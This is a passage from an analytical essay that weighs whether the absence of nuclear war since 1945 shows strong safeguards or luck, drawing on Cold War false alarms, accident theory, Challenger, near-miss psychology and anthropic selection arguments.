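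But the first attempted repair did not work. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter, describes a change that NORAD made to its computer program after 3 June so that the system would recognise the error if it came back. The error came back on 6 June, and the new program did not identify it immediately. Brown also told Carter that engineers had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. NORAD's commander acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the 1979 alarm had happened either. Engineers can be much more confident in a repair when they can reproduce the fault at will.

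Repairs could not remove false alarms in general either. GAO warned that sensors could still mistake a harmless event for a launch, because no system can cover every exception. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, which summarises GAO's testimony of September 1985, reports that NORAD had added backup systems but still used incompatible computers, was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply, and still had false events. Blair's account is somewhat more encouraging. He wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures, which is what one would expect if the new checks were catching errors earlier.

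The timing of the repairs is less encouraging. In 1978 GAO had recommended replacing NORAD's main computers and improving its power supply. GAO later reported that nobody took effective action, and that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of the big false alarms. The auditors traced the alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks, not to those computers. Still, a written warning about known weaknesses had brought little change, whereas a public scare led to a test centre within a year. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews in every nuclear-armed state, to find such weaknesses before an alarm exposes them. The network and its partners have urged these reviews since 2020.

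## The view that the record shows luck

People who attribute the record to luck claim that the good outcomes depended on circumstances nobody had arranged, such as who was on shift, where a signalman was standing, or whether a third phone call reached Brzezinski before he rang the President. They can still admire Petrov and Arkhipov. But if they are right, the record is weak evidence of what will happen next time, because the circumstances may not recur.

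The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has done much to turn this idea into a research programme. He attributes an outcome to luck when an unwanted nuclear explosion is avoided either independently of the practices meant to control the weapons or because those practices failed. The blocked stairs on B-59 would be an example of the first kind of luck, while the second would include a disaster prevented by an officer who ignored a bad procedure, however wise he was.

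Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He traces it to three failures to learn from past crises, and uses France as his main case because some sources of overconfidence are especially strong there. He thought the problem was more urgent because the last senior witness of the Cuban missile crisis had died. Such overconfidence reinforces itself if officials credit every escape to good management, because even a lucky escape then makes them more confident when it should make them less so.

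### Thirteen cases and how they were chosen

The claim that individuals have "saved the day" comes from Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) in *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study that Pelopidas co-wrote. The study covers 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, including most of the alarms described above and less familiar episodes such as the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the failed Soviet coup of 1991 and two crises between India and Pakistan.

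*Too Close for Comfort* covers 13 cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. It leaves out accidents with the weapons themselves, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961, which it attributes to deliberate hedging by both sides. It warns that the 13 cases may be the whole set or only a small part of it, and that states which release more information attract more scrutiny. It found no reported Chinese case, but doesn't take this as a sign that China has had none.

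Lewis and colleagues credit many of the good outcomes to what they call prudent judgement. They distinguish it from trained judgement, because it may involve disobeying orders, and from gut feeling, because it involves recognising what one does not know. Besides Petrov, they mention Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer who correctly judged that an emergency call from the spy Oleg Penkovsky was a fraud, and Charles Maultsby, an American pilot who strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban crisis, realised his mistake and found his way out.

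The choice of cases weakens this finding. The authors say they excluded Berlin partly because they wanted to study how human factors such as prudent judgement had prevented nuclear use. Cases chosen with that aim can show that prudent judgement sometimes matters, but not how often.

Their recommendation to train officers in good judgement and in listening to their intuition also fits awkwardly with the idea that the world was lucky. If such training works, prudent officers are a safeguard a state can deliberately produce. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a short article about the study he co-wrote, Aghlani asks how long the world can depend on people making the right decisions. The answer depends on whether past caution had a stable cause.

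### Safeguards that cause accidents

Much of the reassuring view rests on the layers of checks behind any one person. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to distrust such layers in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, with parts that can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, several small failures can combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

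On this theory, a safeguard can make matters worse by adding parts and connections that can fail in new ways. NORAD's line-test message, the source of the false warnings of June 1980, is an example.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against high-reliability theory using the history of American nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to care about safety, so they were a favourable case for high-reliability theory. The absence of an accidental war seemed to support it, but Sagan found many more dangerous failures in the records of the Cuban missile crisis and later incidents than the theory predicted. He also found that the organisations involved often learned little from these failures. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

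One of his cases concerns Thule Air Base in Greenland, where a radar watched for Soviet missiles. If Thule went silent, NORAD would need to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby so that its crew could check. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs. The crew bailed out over the base, and the empty aircraft crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres away. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

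If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft whose crew was supposed to report why the radar had lost contact, just as it would have in a Soviet attack. The safeguard had created a new way for a convincing false alarm to occur. Nobody was at the controls, so where the aircraft came down was luck by any definition.

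Layers can also fail together. If three independent checks each miss an error one time in a hundred, all three will miss it only one time in a million. In August 2007, according to Lewis and colleagues, airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 by mistake. The first crew did not properly check the missiles in the storage facility. Three different groups were then supposed to make three more checks, but these did not take place as they should have. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and the missiles were missing for 36 hours. Whatever led one group to skip its check may well have led the others to skip theirs, in which case the one-in-a-million figure does not apply.

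Perrow's theory has a serious weakness as a guide to the future. It implies that accidents will happen in certain systems but not how often, so it is compatible with almost any length of peace. The known accidents are also ambiguous evidence. The Pentagon officially recognises 32 of the worst kind of nuclear weapons accident, but Drollette (2023), in *Introduction*, reports that the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds. If he is right, more went wrong than the public knew, but the last barrier, the design of the weapon itself, also held more often, since none of the accidents led to a nuclear explosion.

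### The shuttle flights before Challenger

The best-known argument against trusting past success comes from spaceflight. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the disaster and wrote an appendix to its report.

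In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

Before the Challenger disaster, engineers found eroded O-rings after shuttle flights, but officials came to accept the erosion because the shuttles had returned safely. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes Feynman's view that officials had fooled themselves by mistaking a warning for a sign of resilience. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. Since a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design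 did not allow for any erosion. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why some flights caused more erosion than others, so officials had no basis for assuming that the erosion on the next flight would stop at a third.

He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Suppose a player doesn't know whether a six-chamber revolver is empty or holds one bullet. He spins the cylinder, fires and survives. Survival was certain if the revolver was empty and had a probability of 5/6 if it was loaded, so the likelihood ratio is 1.2 in favour of an empty revolver, and he has a slight reason to feel safer. But if he has already seen the bullet, he learns nothing from surviving, and the risk after another spin is still 1 in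 6. The eroded rings were like a glimpse of the bullet, because they were far more probable if something was wrong with the joint than if it was working as designed. Officials made the mistake of leaving that evidence out when they counted safe landings.

The shuttles' safe landings were weak evidence that the risk was low. They had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of 24 safe flights was about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore favored the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss before a risk of 1 in 100 became hard to believe. Challenger also took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and cold stiffens the rubber seals, so the earlier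 flights had not tested them under the same conditions.

Feynman objected to relying on past survival when nobody completely understood the danger. The earlier flights would have been a good reason for confidence if engineers had known what caused the erosion, had found by testing how much erosion a ring could safely withstand, and had then seen the damage stay well below that limit on flights like the next one. A very large number of flights under similar conditions could also have supported a low estimate of the risk, even without a full explanation.

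Nuclear false alarms rarely meet either standard. Engineers identified the circuit behind the alarms of June 1980 but could not make it fail again, and serious alarms have been few and unlike one another. These alarms differ from the O-ring case, though, because when officers recognise an alarm as false, one barrier has failed and another has worked as intended. Counting only the peaceful ending would repeat NASA's mistake, but the officers' success is still evidence and belongs in the record alongside the alarm.

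### How people react to near misses

NASA's managers were not unusual. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people treat near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a manager whose decisions on a space project led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, so most of them were judging the manager by the outcome.

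In the second set of experiments, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to choose between driving on through a dangerous dust storm and waiting. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on the chance of failure, but only some participants also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more likely to take the risk, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers' explanation is that the same probability felt less dangerous after a few near misses, and that people acted on that feeling.

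In a later series of experiments, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Participants decided whether to protect themselves against a hazard, for instance by evacuating before a hurricane. Other versions concerned a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for participants with different amounts of real experience of such hazards.

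AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, goes further and says the research is "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming. The 2012 results suggest that presenting a warning in the right way can reverse this effect. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to both precaution, in NORAD's repairs, and reassurance, in Brown's memorandum to Carter.

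These experiments support Pelopidas's account of overconfidence better than they support the claim that luck prevented a nuclear war. Tinsley and colleagues define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and they explicitly exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. The dispute is over whether the Petrov incident was a near miss in this sense or one of those efforts.

### What would otherwise have happened

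The researchers who ran these experiments set the risk themselves, so they knew when reassurance was a mistake, but nobody knows what the risk was on the night of Petrov's alarm. Anyone who says that luck prevented a war has to estimate what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different. Critics complain that people who credit luck assume this estimate instead of defending it.

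Some of the writing on the subject deserves this complaint. Lewis and colleagues state that Petrov's decision ensured that no launch based on a misperception could be authorised. This assumes that his superiors might otherwise have launched, which Podvig denies. Lewis and colleagues are more careful about the false alarm of November 1979, writing only that Brzezinski's one-minute delay may have been crucial.

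Pelopidas's definition partly avoids the problem, because it concerns the cause of the outcome and does not require an estimate of the chance of disaster. But a historian can show that nobody controlled an outcome without showing that a bad outcome was likely. For example, an asteroid that passes far from the Earth misses us regardless of anything we do, but it is not a narrow escape. Defenders of the record must also show that a disaster was likely when they credit the controls with preventing one.

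Historians can reduce the guesswork by comparing cases, and Bennett recommends comparing close calls with episodes in which leaders were much further from using nuclear weapons. The four submarines sent to Cuba allow a rough comparison. Arkhipov was aboard only one of them, B-59, and the other three did not fire their nuclear torpedoes either. Restraint therefore did not generally depend on him, though it may have aboard B-59, where the captain had lost his temper.

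Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, criticises treating luck and skill as alternatives. Passengers who land safely usually credit the pilot and the aircraft, but some flights crash despite good pilots and good aircraft, so every safe landing also owes something to luck. He thinks the same is true of the absence of nuclear war since 1945, and adds that "good luck eventually runs out".

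That last step depends on how the annual risk will change. If it stays at 1%, or any other fixed level above zero, war becomes almost certain over a long enough period. But if it is 1% for a decade and then halves every decade after that, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 18%. Rendall allows for this by saying that war is on its way "barring major change", so the disagreement is over whether states will reduce the risk, and how fast.

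### Whether the duty roster was luck

The most popular example of luck in the record is that Petrov was on duty in the bunker when another officer could easily have been. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war* treats luck and contingency as interchangeable, and in that sense it was certainly lucky that Petrov had the shift. But the outcome was lucky only if the other officers would have acted differently. If most of them would also have reported a false alarm, it hardly mattered who was on duty.

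Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that nine in ten officers on the roster would have done what Petrov did or that only one in ten would. She also assumes that the timing of the alarm was unrelated to who was on duty. She then learns that the officer on duty reported the alarm as false. This was nine times more probable if nine in ten would have done so, so her probability for the higher share rises from 50% to 90%. Taken alone, Petrov's decision is therefore evidence that his colleagues would have done the same. The evidence is weaker if she might never have heard about the alarm had the officer passed it on and a later centre quietly rejected it.

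To conclude that the roster was luck, she needs other evidence strong enough to overcome that factor of nine. Petrov believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack, and Lewis and colleagues judged that his scientific background let him analyse the data in a way regular operators weren't trained to. But these two pieces of evidence are not independent, because the sources Lewis and colleagues cite in that passage are press interviews with Petrov. The reasons he gave also required no special training, only the briefings and the radar data.

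Petrov worked on the system's software and had good reason to know how immature it was, which might have helped him make the right call. If the regular officers trusted the computer more than he did, s could have been low. Nobody seems to have asked enough of them to find out, and their answers decades later would be poor evidence of what they would have done at the time. The evidence therefore doesn't justify confidence in the popular view that only Petrov could have made the right call, or in the opposite view that anyone would have.

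Even a high value of s would not show that the Soviet Union had designed a good safeguard. Perhaps most officers would have dismissed the alarm because everyone in the bunker knew the satellites were unreliable. Nobody had planned this distrust as a protection, so Pelopidas could reasonably call it luck, but it would have worked on most nights. It would also have weakened as engineers improved the system and officers learned to trust it.

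## The view that survivors could have seen nothing else

People who credit luck still think we could have learned something from the record. A more radical view is that we can learn almost nothing from the absence of a disaster. If a failed safeguard would have ended humanity, every historian will find an unbroken run of successes, even if the safeguards were terrible and people survived by a fluke.

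*Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post about mutually assured destruction, describes how people apply this view to the Cold War. Defenders of nuclear deterrence say it worked because each superpower held back for fear of the other's weapons. Their opponents reply that success was the only result anyone could have observed, so we don't know how useful deterrence was.

This is an extreme case of survivorship bias, the selection effect of seeing only the cases that survived. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* retells the standard example from the Second World War. Analysts counted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to put it where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Wald at least knew that some aircraft were missing, whereas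 nobody has a list of the civilisations that destroyed themselves.

### What the Earth's survival shows

Physicists met the problem before anyone modelled it for nuclear war. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that could destroy the planet, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They thought that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gave "a false sense of security" about how rare such events are. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone who looked back would still be on a planet that had escaped so far.

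Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation, which our survival does not guarantee. If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise early in the universe's history, before a catastrophe reached them. But the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that sterilising catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

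Their limit does not apply to disasters that people cause, and they name nuclear annihilation as an example. The equivalent evidence for nuclear war would be data on other civilisations that had built nuclear weapons, and we have none.

### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of surviving it

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the argument its name and its best-known mathematical form. Strictly, the shadow is the set of catastrophes that no one could find in their own past, but people also use the phrase for the bias that is supposed to result. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already used the core of the model to argue that the Earth's past is a poor guide to how often catastrophes strike other planets.

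The model concerns a single possible catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability that it happens in a given period and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. There are three possible histories:

- no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P;
- a catastrophe that humanity survives, with probability P × Q;
- a catastrophe that humanity does not survive, with probability P × (1 − Q).

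Only the first two leave anyone to look back. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a survivor has a catastrophe in her past is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and colleagues take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 as an example. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive it on 50 of those. The other 500 planets would have no eruption, so 550 planets would have observers, and only 50 of these, or about 9%, would have the eruption in their past. If the observers pooled their geological records and took that share as the true rate, they would put the chance of an eruption at about 9% when it was 50%.

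Dividing the true probability by the one that survivors find gives what the paper calls the overconfidence parameter:

P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

In the example this is 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. It gets larger as the catastrophe gets rarer, reaching about 9.9 if P is 0.01 and Q stays at 0.1. It grows without limit as the catastrophe gets deadlier. Sandberg says "the world will look safer the more dangerous it is." An event that nobody can survive, for instance, never appears in anybody's past, however common it is.

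The paper applies this to an argument about particle physics. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders would not trigger vacuum decay, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us, since nobody could have observed vacuum decay if it had happened.

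But the paper deals mainly with natural hazards and mentions nuclear war only as an example of an existential risk. According to the paper, the bias should affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still very uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on the Earth. Evidence from beyond the Earth reduces the bias. For example, astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids with telescopes instead of only counting old craters. The risk of nuclear war is very uncertain, and human history is the only record we can estimate it from. It is much less clear that a nuclear war could have destroyed our species.

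The model calculates what survivors would find given a known P, whereas anyone studying the nuclear record has to estimate P from what survivors found. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow does not get in the way of this, and that an observer with a long enough record can trust the frequency of eruptions in it.

### What surviving many disasters implies

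Ćirković and colleagues also give a more general formula, and it is less gloomy than their example. Suppose there are N occasions on which a disaster could happen. Each time it happens with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that exactly k disasters happen and that observers survive them all is

(number of ways to choose k occasions out of N) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k.

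The last factor matters most here. If β is high, 1 − β is small, and raising it to the power k makes it tiny. Each survived disaster is therefore evidence against high lethality. The paper itself notes that a record with no disasters carries no information about β, but that high values of β become less probable as k rises, because disasters this common cannot be extremely severe.

The effect is strong even after a few survived disasters. Suppose the analyst starts by treating all values of β between 0 and 1 as equally likely, as the paper does. After k survived disasters, her average estimate of β is 1 / (k + 2), so it falls from 1/2 with no survived disasters to 1/6 with four. Over the same range, the probability that β is above 1/2 falls from 50% to about 3%.

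For the nuclear record, we can read "disaster" as "challenge". If every safeguard failure would have been lethal, 1 − β is the hold probability r. Four survived challenges then favour strong safeguards by about 13 to 1, as in the first worked example, which involved no anthropic reasoning. So a formula in the paper that made the anthropic shadow famous implies that a run of survived challenges is evidence that safeguards are strong.

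### A world that wanders between calm and crisis

Sandberg later applied the idea directly to nuclear war. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), an interview by Wiblin and Harris, he said that about 70 years without a nuclear war might mean that political leaders and safeguards were very good, or that ours was one of a few very lucky planets. He wanted to know whether we could tell which.

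His model is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The states are levels of international tension, from total peace to serious crisis, and at each step the world moves towards peace or towards danger with equal probability. The next state after serious crisis is nuclear extinction, which is permanent. For simplicity, Sandberg assumes that extinction leaves no observers. He then considers only the surviving worlds and what their inhabitants find in their past.

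Survivors looking back see more moves towards safety than the true odds would suggest. Suppose a world starts one level above serious crisis, so that two steps towards danger would destroy it, and makes three moves, each equally likely to be towards safety or danger. Of the eight possible histories, two begin with two moves towards danger and end in extinction, leaving six. The first move was towards safety in four of those six, so survivors judging by first moves would estimate the chance of a move towards safety at two in three, when it was really one in two. The last move was towards safety in three of the six, which matches the true chance.

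In Sandberg's full model, too, the distortion is greater for the distant past. A world that took a step towards danger long ago has had plenty of time to drift into extinction, so few such worlds are still here. A step taken last year has hardly had time to do any harm. The distortion is also greater when extinction is more likely. If the risk is minor, survivors see roughly the true probabilities, but if most worlds die quickly, the survivors have unusually peaceful histories.

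Without adjusting for selection effects, Sandberg estimates from 70 years without a nuclear war that the average risk is about 1.4% a year, with wide uncertainty. He concludes that selection effects may make such estimates too low. He can't say by how much, because that depends on the probability that a serious crisis turns into nuclear war, which nobody can work out from a history in which none has. He still thinks the argument gives us strong reasons to work harder at reducing the risk than we otherwise would.

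Turchin (2022) goes further in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He argues that if we have survived by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. His main example is runaway global warming, but he lists nuclear war among the other dangers that people may underestimate in this way. The comparison suits the climate better than nuclear war, because it requires something to build up unnoticed towards a threshold, and nothing obvious builds up from one false alarm to the next.

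### A history full of close calls

Sandberg's model raises a difficulty for people who combine the anthropic argument with a long list of near misses. If crises were usually fatal, survivors should mostly look back on a calm history. But the Cold War was not calm, and its crises and alarms are why people began to worry.

Some invented numbers show how far this objection goes. Divide history into ten periods and compare three kinds of world.

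| Kind of world | Chance of a crisis in each period | Chance that a crisis is fatal | Share of periods with a crisis in survivors' records | Chance of surviving all ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional, deadly crises | 50% | 90% | 9% | about 1 in 400 |
| Occasional, mild crises | 50% | 10% | 47% | 60% |
| Near-constant, deadly crises | 90% | 90% | 47% | about 1 in 16 million |

Suppose a historian finds crises in five of the ten periods. If crises are occasional and deadly, hardly any survivor would find that many. Even if she takes her own survival for granted, her finding is about 250 times more probable if crises are mild than if they are deadly. The close calls are therefore good evidence against one version of the anthropic argument.

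But they can't distinguish mild crises from near-constant, deadly ones. In both cases survivors find crises in 47% of periods, because most periods with deadly crises have disappeared along with the worlds those crises destroyed. The two cases differ only in how likely anyone was to survive. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the mild crises by a factor of nearly ten million. If it doesn't, the record gives the historian no reason to change her mind about which case is more likely. Whether the shadow matters for the nuclear record therefore depends largely on whether survival counts as evidence.

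*Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, quotes a 2021 conversation in which the podcast host Julia Galef and the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the same question. Galef said she would have put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 25% in many of the near misses. The chance of getting through ten independent risks of that size is only about 6%. Galef concluded that her estimates might be wrong, and Ord agreed that such estimates very easily go wrong. The opening post asks why neither considered the anthropic explanation, since a selection effect would produce this pattern, in which each estimate seems reasonable but together they make survival look very unlikely.

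One reply in *Nuclear war anthropics* is that selection does not favour extreme luck. If either a little luck or a great deal of it could have saved us, we should expect that it was a little. A world with lower risks needs less luck to survive, so we should look for explanations in which the risks were lower before accepting a long string of lucky escapes. Ord himself had written in *The Precipice* that selection effects do not seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he added that only a few papers had studied the question.

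### Dangers that never coincide

If the anthropic shadow is real, it might leave traces. In *Anthropic signature*, Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Sandberg's at Oxford, suggested looking for two dangers that would cause extinction only in combination. His example was a large pandemic during a large recession, when governments would be too weak to respond. Survivors could find either in their past, but never both together. So even if the two dangers were independent, they would look anti-correlated, with one tending to be absent when the other was present. Small pandemics and small recessions would show no such pattern, because together they would not cause extinction.

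In the simplest case, which Sandberg worked out, two dangers each have an independent 50% chance of happening, and everyone dies only if both happen. Survivors are then equally likely to have faced neither danger, only the first, or only the second, so among survivors the correlation between the two dangers is −0.5. It is not −1 because in a third of the cases with survivors, neither happens.

In principle, we could test the nuclear record this way. Blair's account of the American warning system suggested that a false alarm may be most dangerous when leaders already expect war. If false alarms at such times were usually fatal, survivors should find that most serious mishaps had happened in quiet times. October 1962 does not fit this pattern, because several things went wrong during the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War and people survived them. Besides the events on B-59 and Maultsby's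 accidental flight into Soviet airspace, Sandberg mentions a false alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where a bear set off events that nearly launched nuclear-armed interceptors.

That counts somewhat against a strong anthropic effect, but forces on alert have more opportunities for accidents, and historians have studied the Cuban crisis more closely than an ordinary month in peacetime. Either could hide an anti-correlation. There is also far too little data. In the simplest version of Armstrong's idea, if each danger has a 10% chance of occurring in any year, the correlation is only −0.1, and it would take about 400 years of records to tell that apart from chance with reasonable confidence. A commenter on *Anthropic signature* points out that common dangers would be easier to test, but that finding the pattern would be terrible news because the fatal combination could then happen soon.

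### Many worlds

Anyone who thinks the safeguards were weak has to accept that our survival was a remarkable coincidence. One way to make it less remarkable is to suppose that there are many worlds that share a history until 1945 and then diverge. Perhaps most of them have had a nuclear war. If there are enough worlds, some will avoid one by luck alone, and only the people in those worlds will wonder why they survived.

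The reasoning comes from a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that the laws of physics suit life so precisely that somebody must have designed them. A common reply is that there may be many universes with different laws. Some would then suit life by chance, and living things would find themselves in one of those. If this reply defeats the argument for a designer, a parallel reply seems to defeat the argument that we survived because our safeguards were well designed.

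With enough worlds, somebody survives whether safeguards are strong or weak, so the fact that somebody survived has a likelihood ratio of 1. But we also know that people survived in this world, and the existence of other worlds does not make that any more probable. Similarly, a visitor who enters a casino and sees a double six has no reason to think that the dice have been rolled all night, because earlier rolls would not have affected this one. Defenders of the many-worlds argument can answer that the visitor would have seen the dice whatever they showed, whereas nobody sees a world without observers. At most, this makes our survival compatible with weak safeguards, without giving any reason to think that the safeguards were weak.

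If there are many worlds, the argument can also be extended to wars that leave some people alive. The extension uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of a group of observers who actually exist, called the reference class. Here the class could be everyone alive today in any of the worlds. Suppose half of the worlds had a war that killed 95% of their people, and their populations did not recover. About 95% of the people alive today would then live in worlds without a war. But if the war killed only a quarter, the figure would be 57%, and survivors who judged the risk by their own history would be only slightly overconfident.

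So the argument depends heavily on how destructive a nuclear war would have been. Sandberg expects hundreds of millions of direct deaths, then a nuclear winter that prevents farming for nearly a decade, though some people near stores of food might live. He says his results change little as long as a war leaves far fewer observers. *Nuclear war anthropics* gives the example of a family that has run a shop in Washington since the 1940s. A war would probably have killed them, so they can learn less about the risk from the peace than a family in New Zealand, who would have been more likely to survive.

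Bloggers were still restating the argument in 2025, sometimes with long lists of nuclear incidents and laboratory leaks. Few of these incidents could have killed everyone, which limits what the argument can explain, because selection hides only failures that leave few or no observers. If a bomb had gone off in a crash, or a submarine had fired one nuclear torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, billions of people would have survived to hear about it. A world with weak safeguards that had survived only by luck would probably have some of these smaller failures in its past. The anthropic shadow doesn't explain why none of the officially recognised American weapons accidents caused a nuclear explosion, unless such an explosion would nearly always have led to a general war. It also doesn't hide every mistaken act of obedience. If an officer had followed a false alarm and been stopped by a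 later barrier, he and others would have survived to tell the story.

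## The reply that survival is ordinary evidence

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He reasons that survival can hardly be evidence of danger, and that it would be strange if it had exactly no bearing on the danger. But he had come to this view only a few months earlier, and five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference disagreed.

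He thinks people go wrong because they have a true sentence in mind that answers a different question. Anyone who discusses the Cold War today has survived it, however dangerous it was. So P(survival | we are asking) is 1 for a safe Cold War and 1 for a dangerous one, and it seems that we can learn nothing from having survived. But the question was about P(safe | survival), and for that Bayes' rule gives

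P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival).

Suppose an analyst thinks the Cold War was equally likely to have been safe, with a 90% chance of survival, or dangerous, with a 30% chance. The overall chance of survival was then 60%, so learning that we survived should raise her probability that it was safe from 50% to 50% × 0.9 / 0.6, or 75%. If she had started at 5%, she would have reached only about 14%. Survival therefore makes it more probable that the Cold War was safe, but doesn't show that it was.

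Some people object that the dead can't be surveyed. A commenter on the post answers with the example of a game show. Six contestants face a challenge that half of them pass, and six others face a harder one that a third of them pass, so three go through from the first group and two from the second. An interviewer who never meets the losers will still find that most of the five who passed had the easier challenge.

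The same commenter points out that nobody should update on their own survival twice. This is hard to avoid with the nuclear record, because anyone who forms a first estimate by reading histories of the Cold War already knows how it ended. That estimate may already include some of the reassurance that survival provides, even before they apply Bayes' rule.

Armstrong later marked the rest of the post as obsolete. In it he had proposed a general method of starting with a prior and updating on the fact that someone like you exists somewhere in the universe. With enough worlds, someone like you would exist however dangerous the Cold War was, so by that method its peaceful end would be almost no evidence of safety. He now thinks that no theory of anthropic probability works when there are duplicates of the same person, and that such puzzles are really about what to decide. His use of Bayes' rule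 for the Cold War appears above the notice, and it still holds if the evidence is that this world survived, not just that some world did.

*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a 2014 essay, makes fun of the same confusion. King George VI had five siblings, and nobody who knows this could exist in a world where he had six. So "otherwise you wouldn't be here to ask" would explain the size of the royal family just as well as it explains the absence of a nuclear war. A reader objected that a war, unlike an extra prince, changes how many people are around to ask questions. That distinction is fair, but the essay has a better example. A man who asks why he is wet after being soaked by a sprinkler wants to know who turned it on, and telling him that dry people never ask doesn't answer his question.

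Another reader imagined historians on Mars who wonder how the Earth avoided blowing itself up. They would exist either way, so they can't answer that they would not be there to ask if it had, and the true explanation should not depend on who is asking. Thomas made the most thorough case against the anthropic shadow in 2024, and a Martian is central to that argument too.

### The net, the dog and the witness on Mars

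Thomas begins with the analogy that makes the shadow plausible. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She hasn't learned whether the pond has smaller fish, because her net could not have held any. Similarly, people who could not have found a fatal catastrophe in their past seem to learn nothing from its absence.

But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, although she still could not have caught one. So the fact that her evidence could not have been different doesn't settle what it supports.

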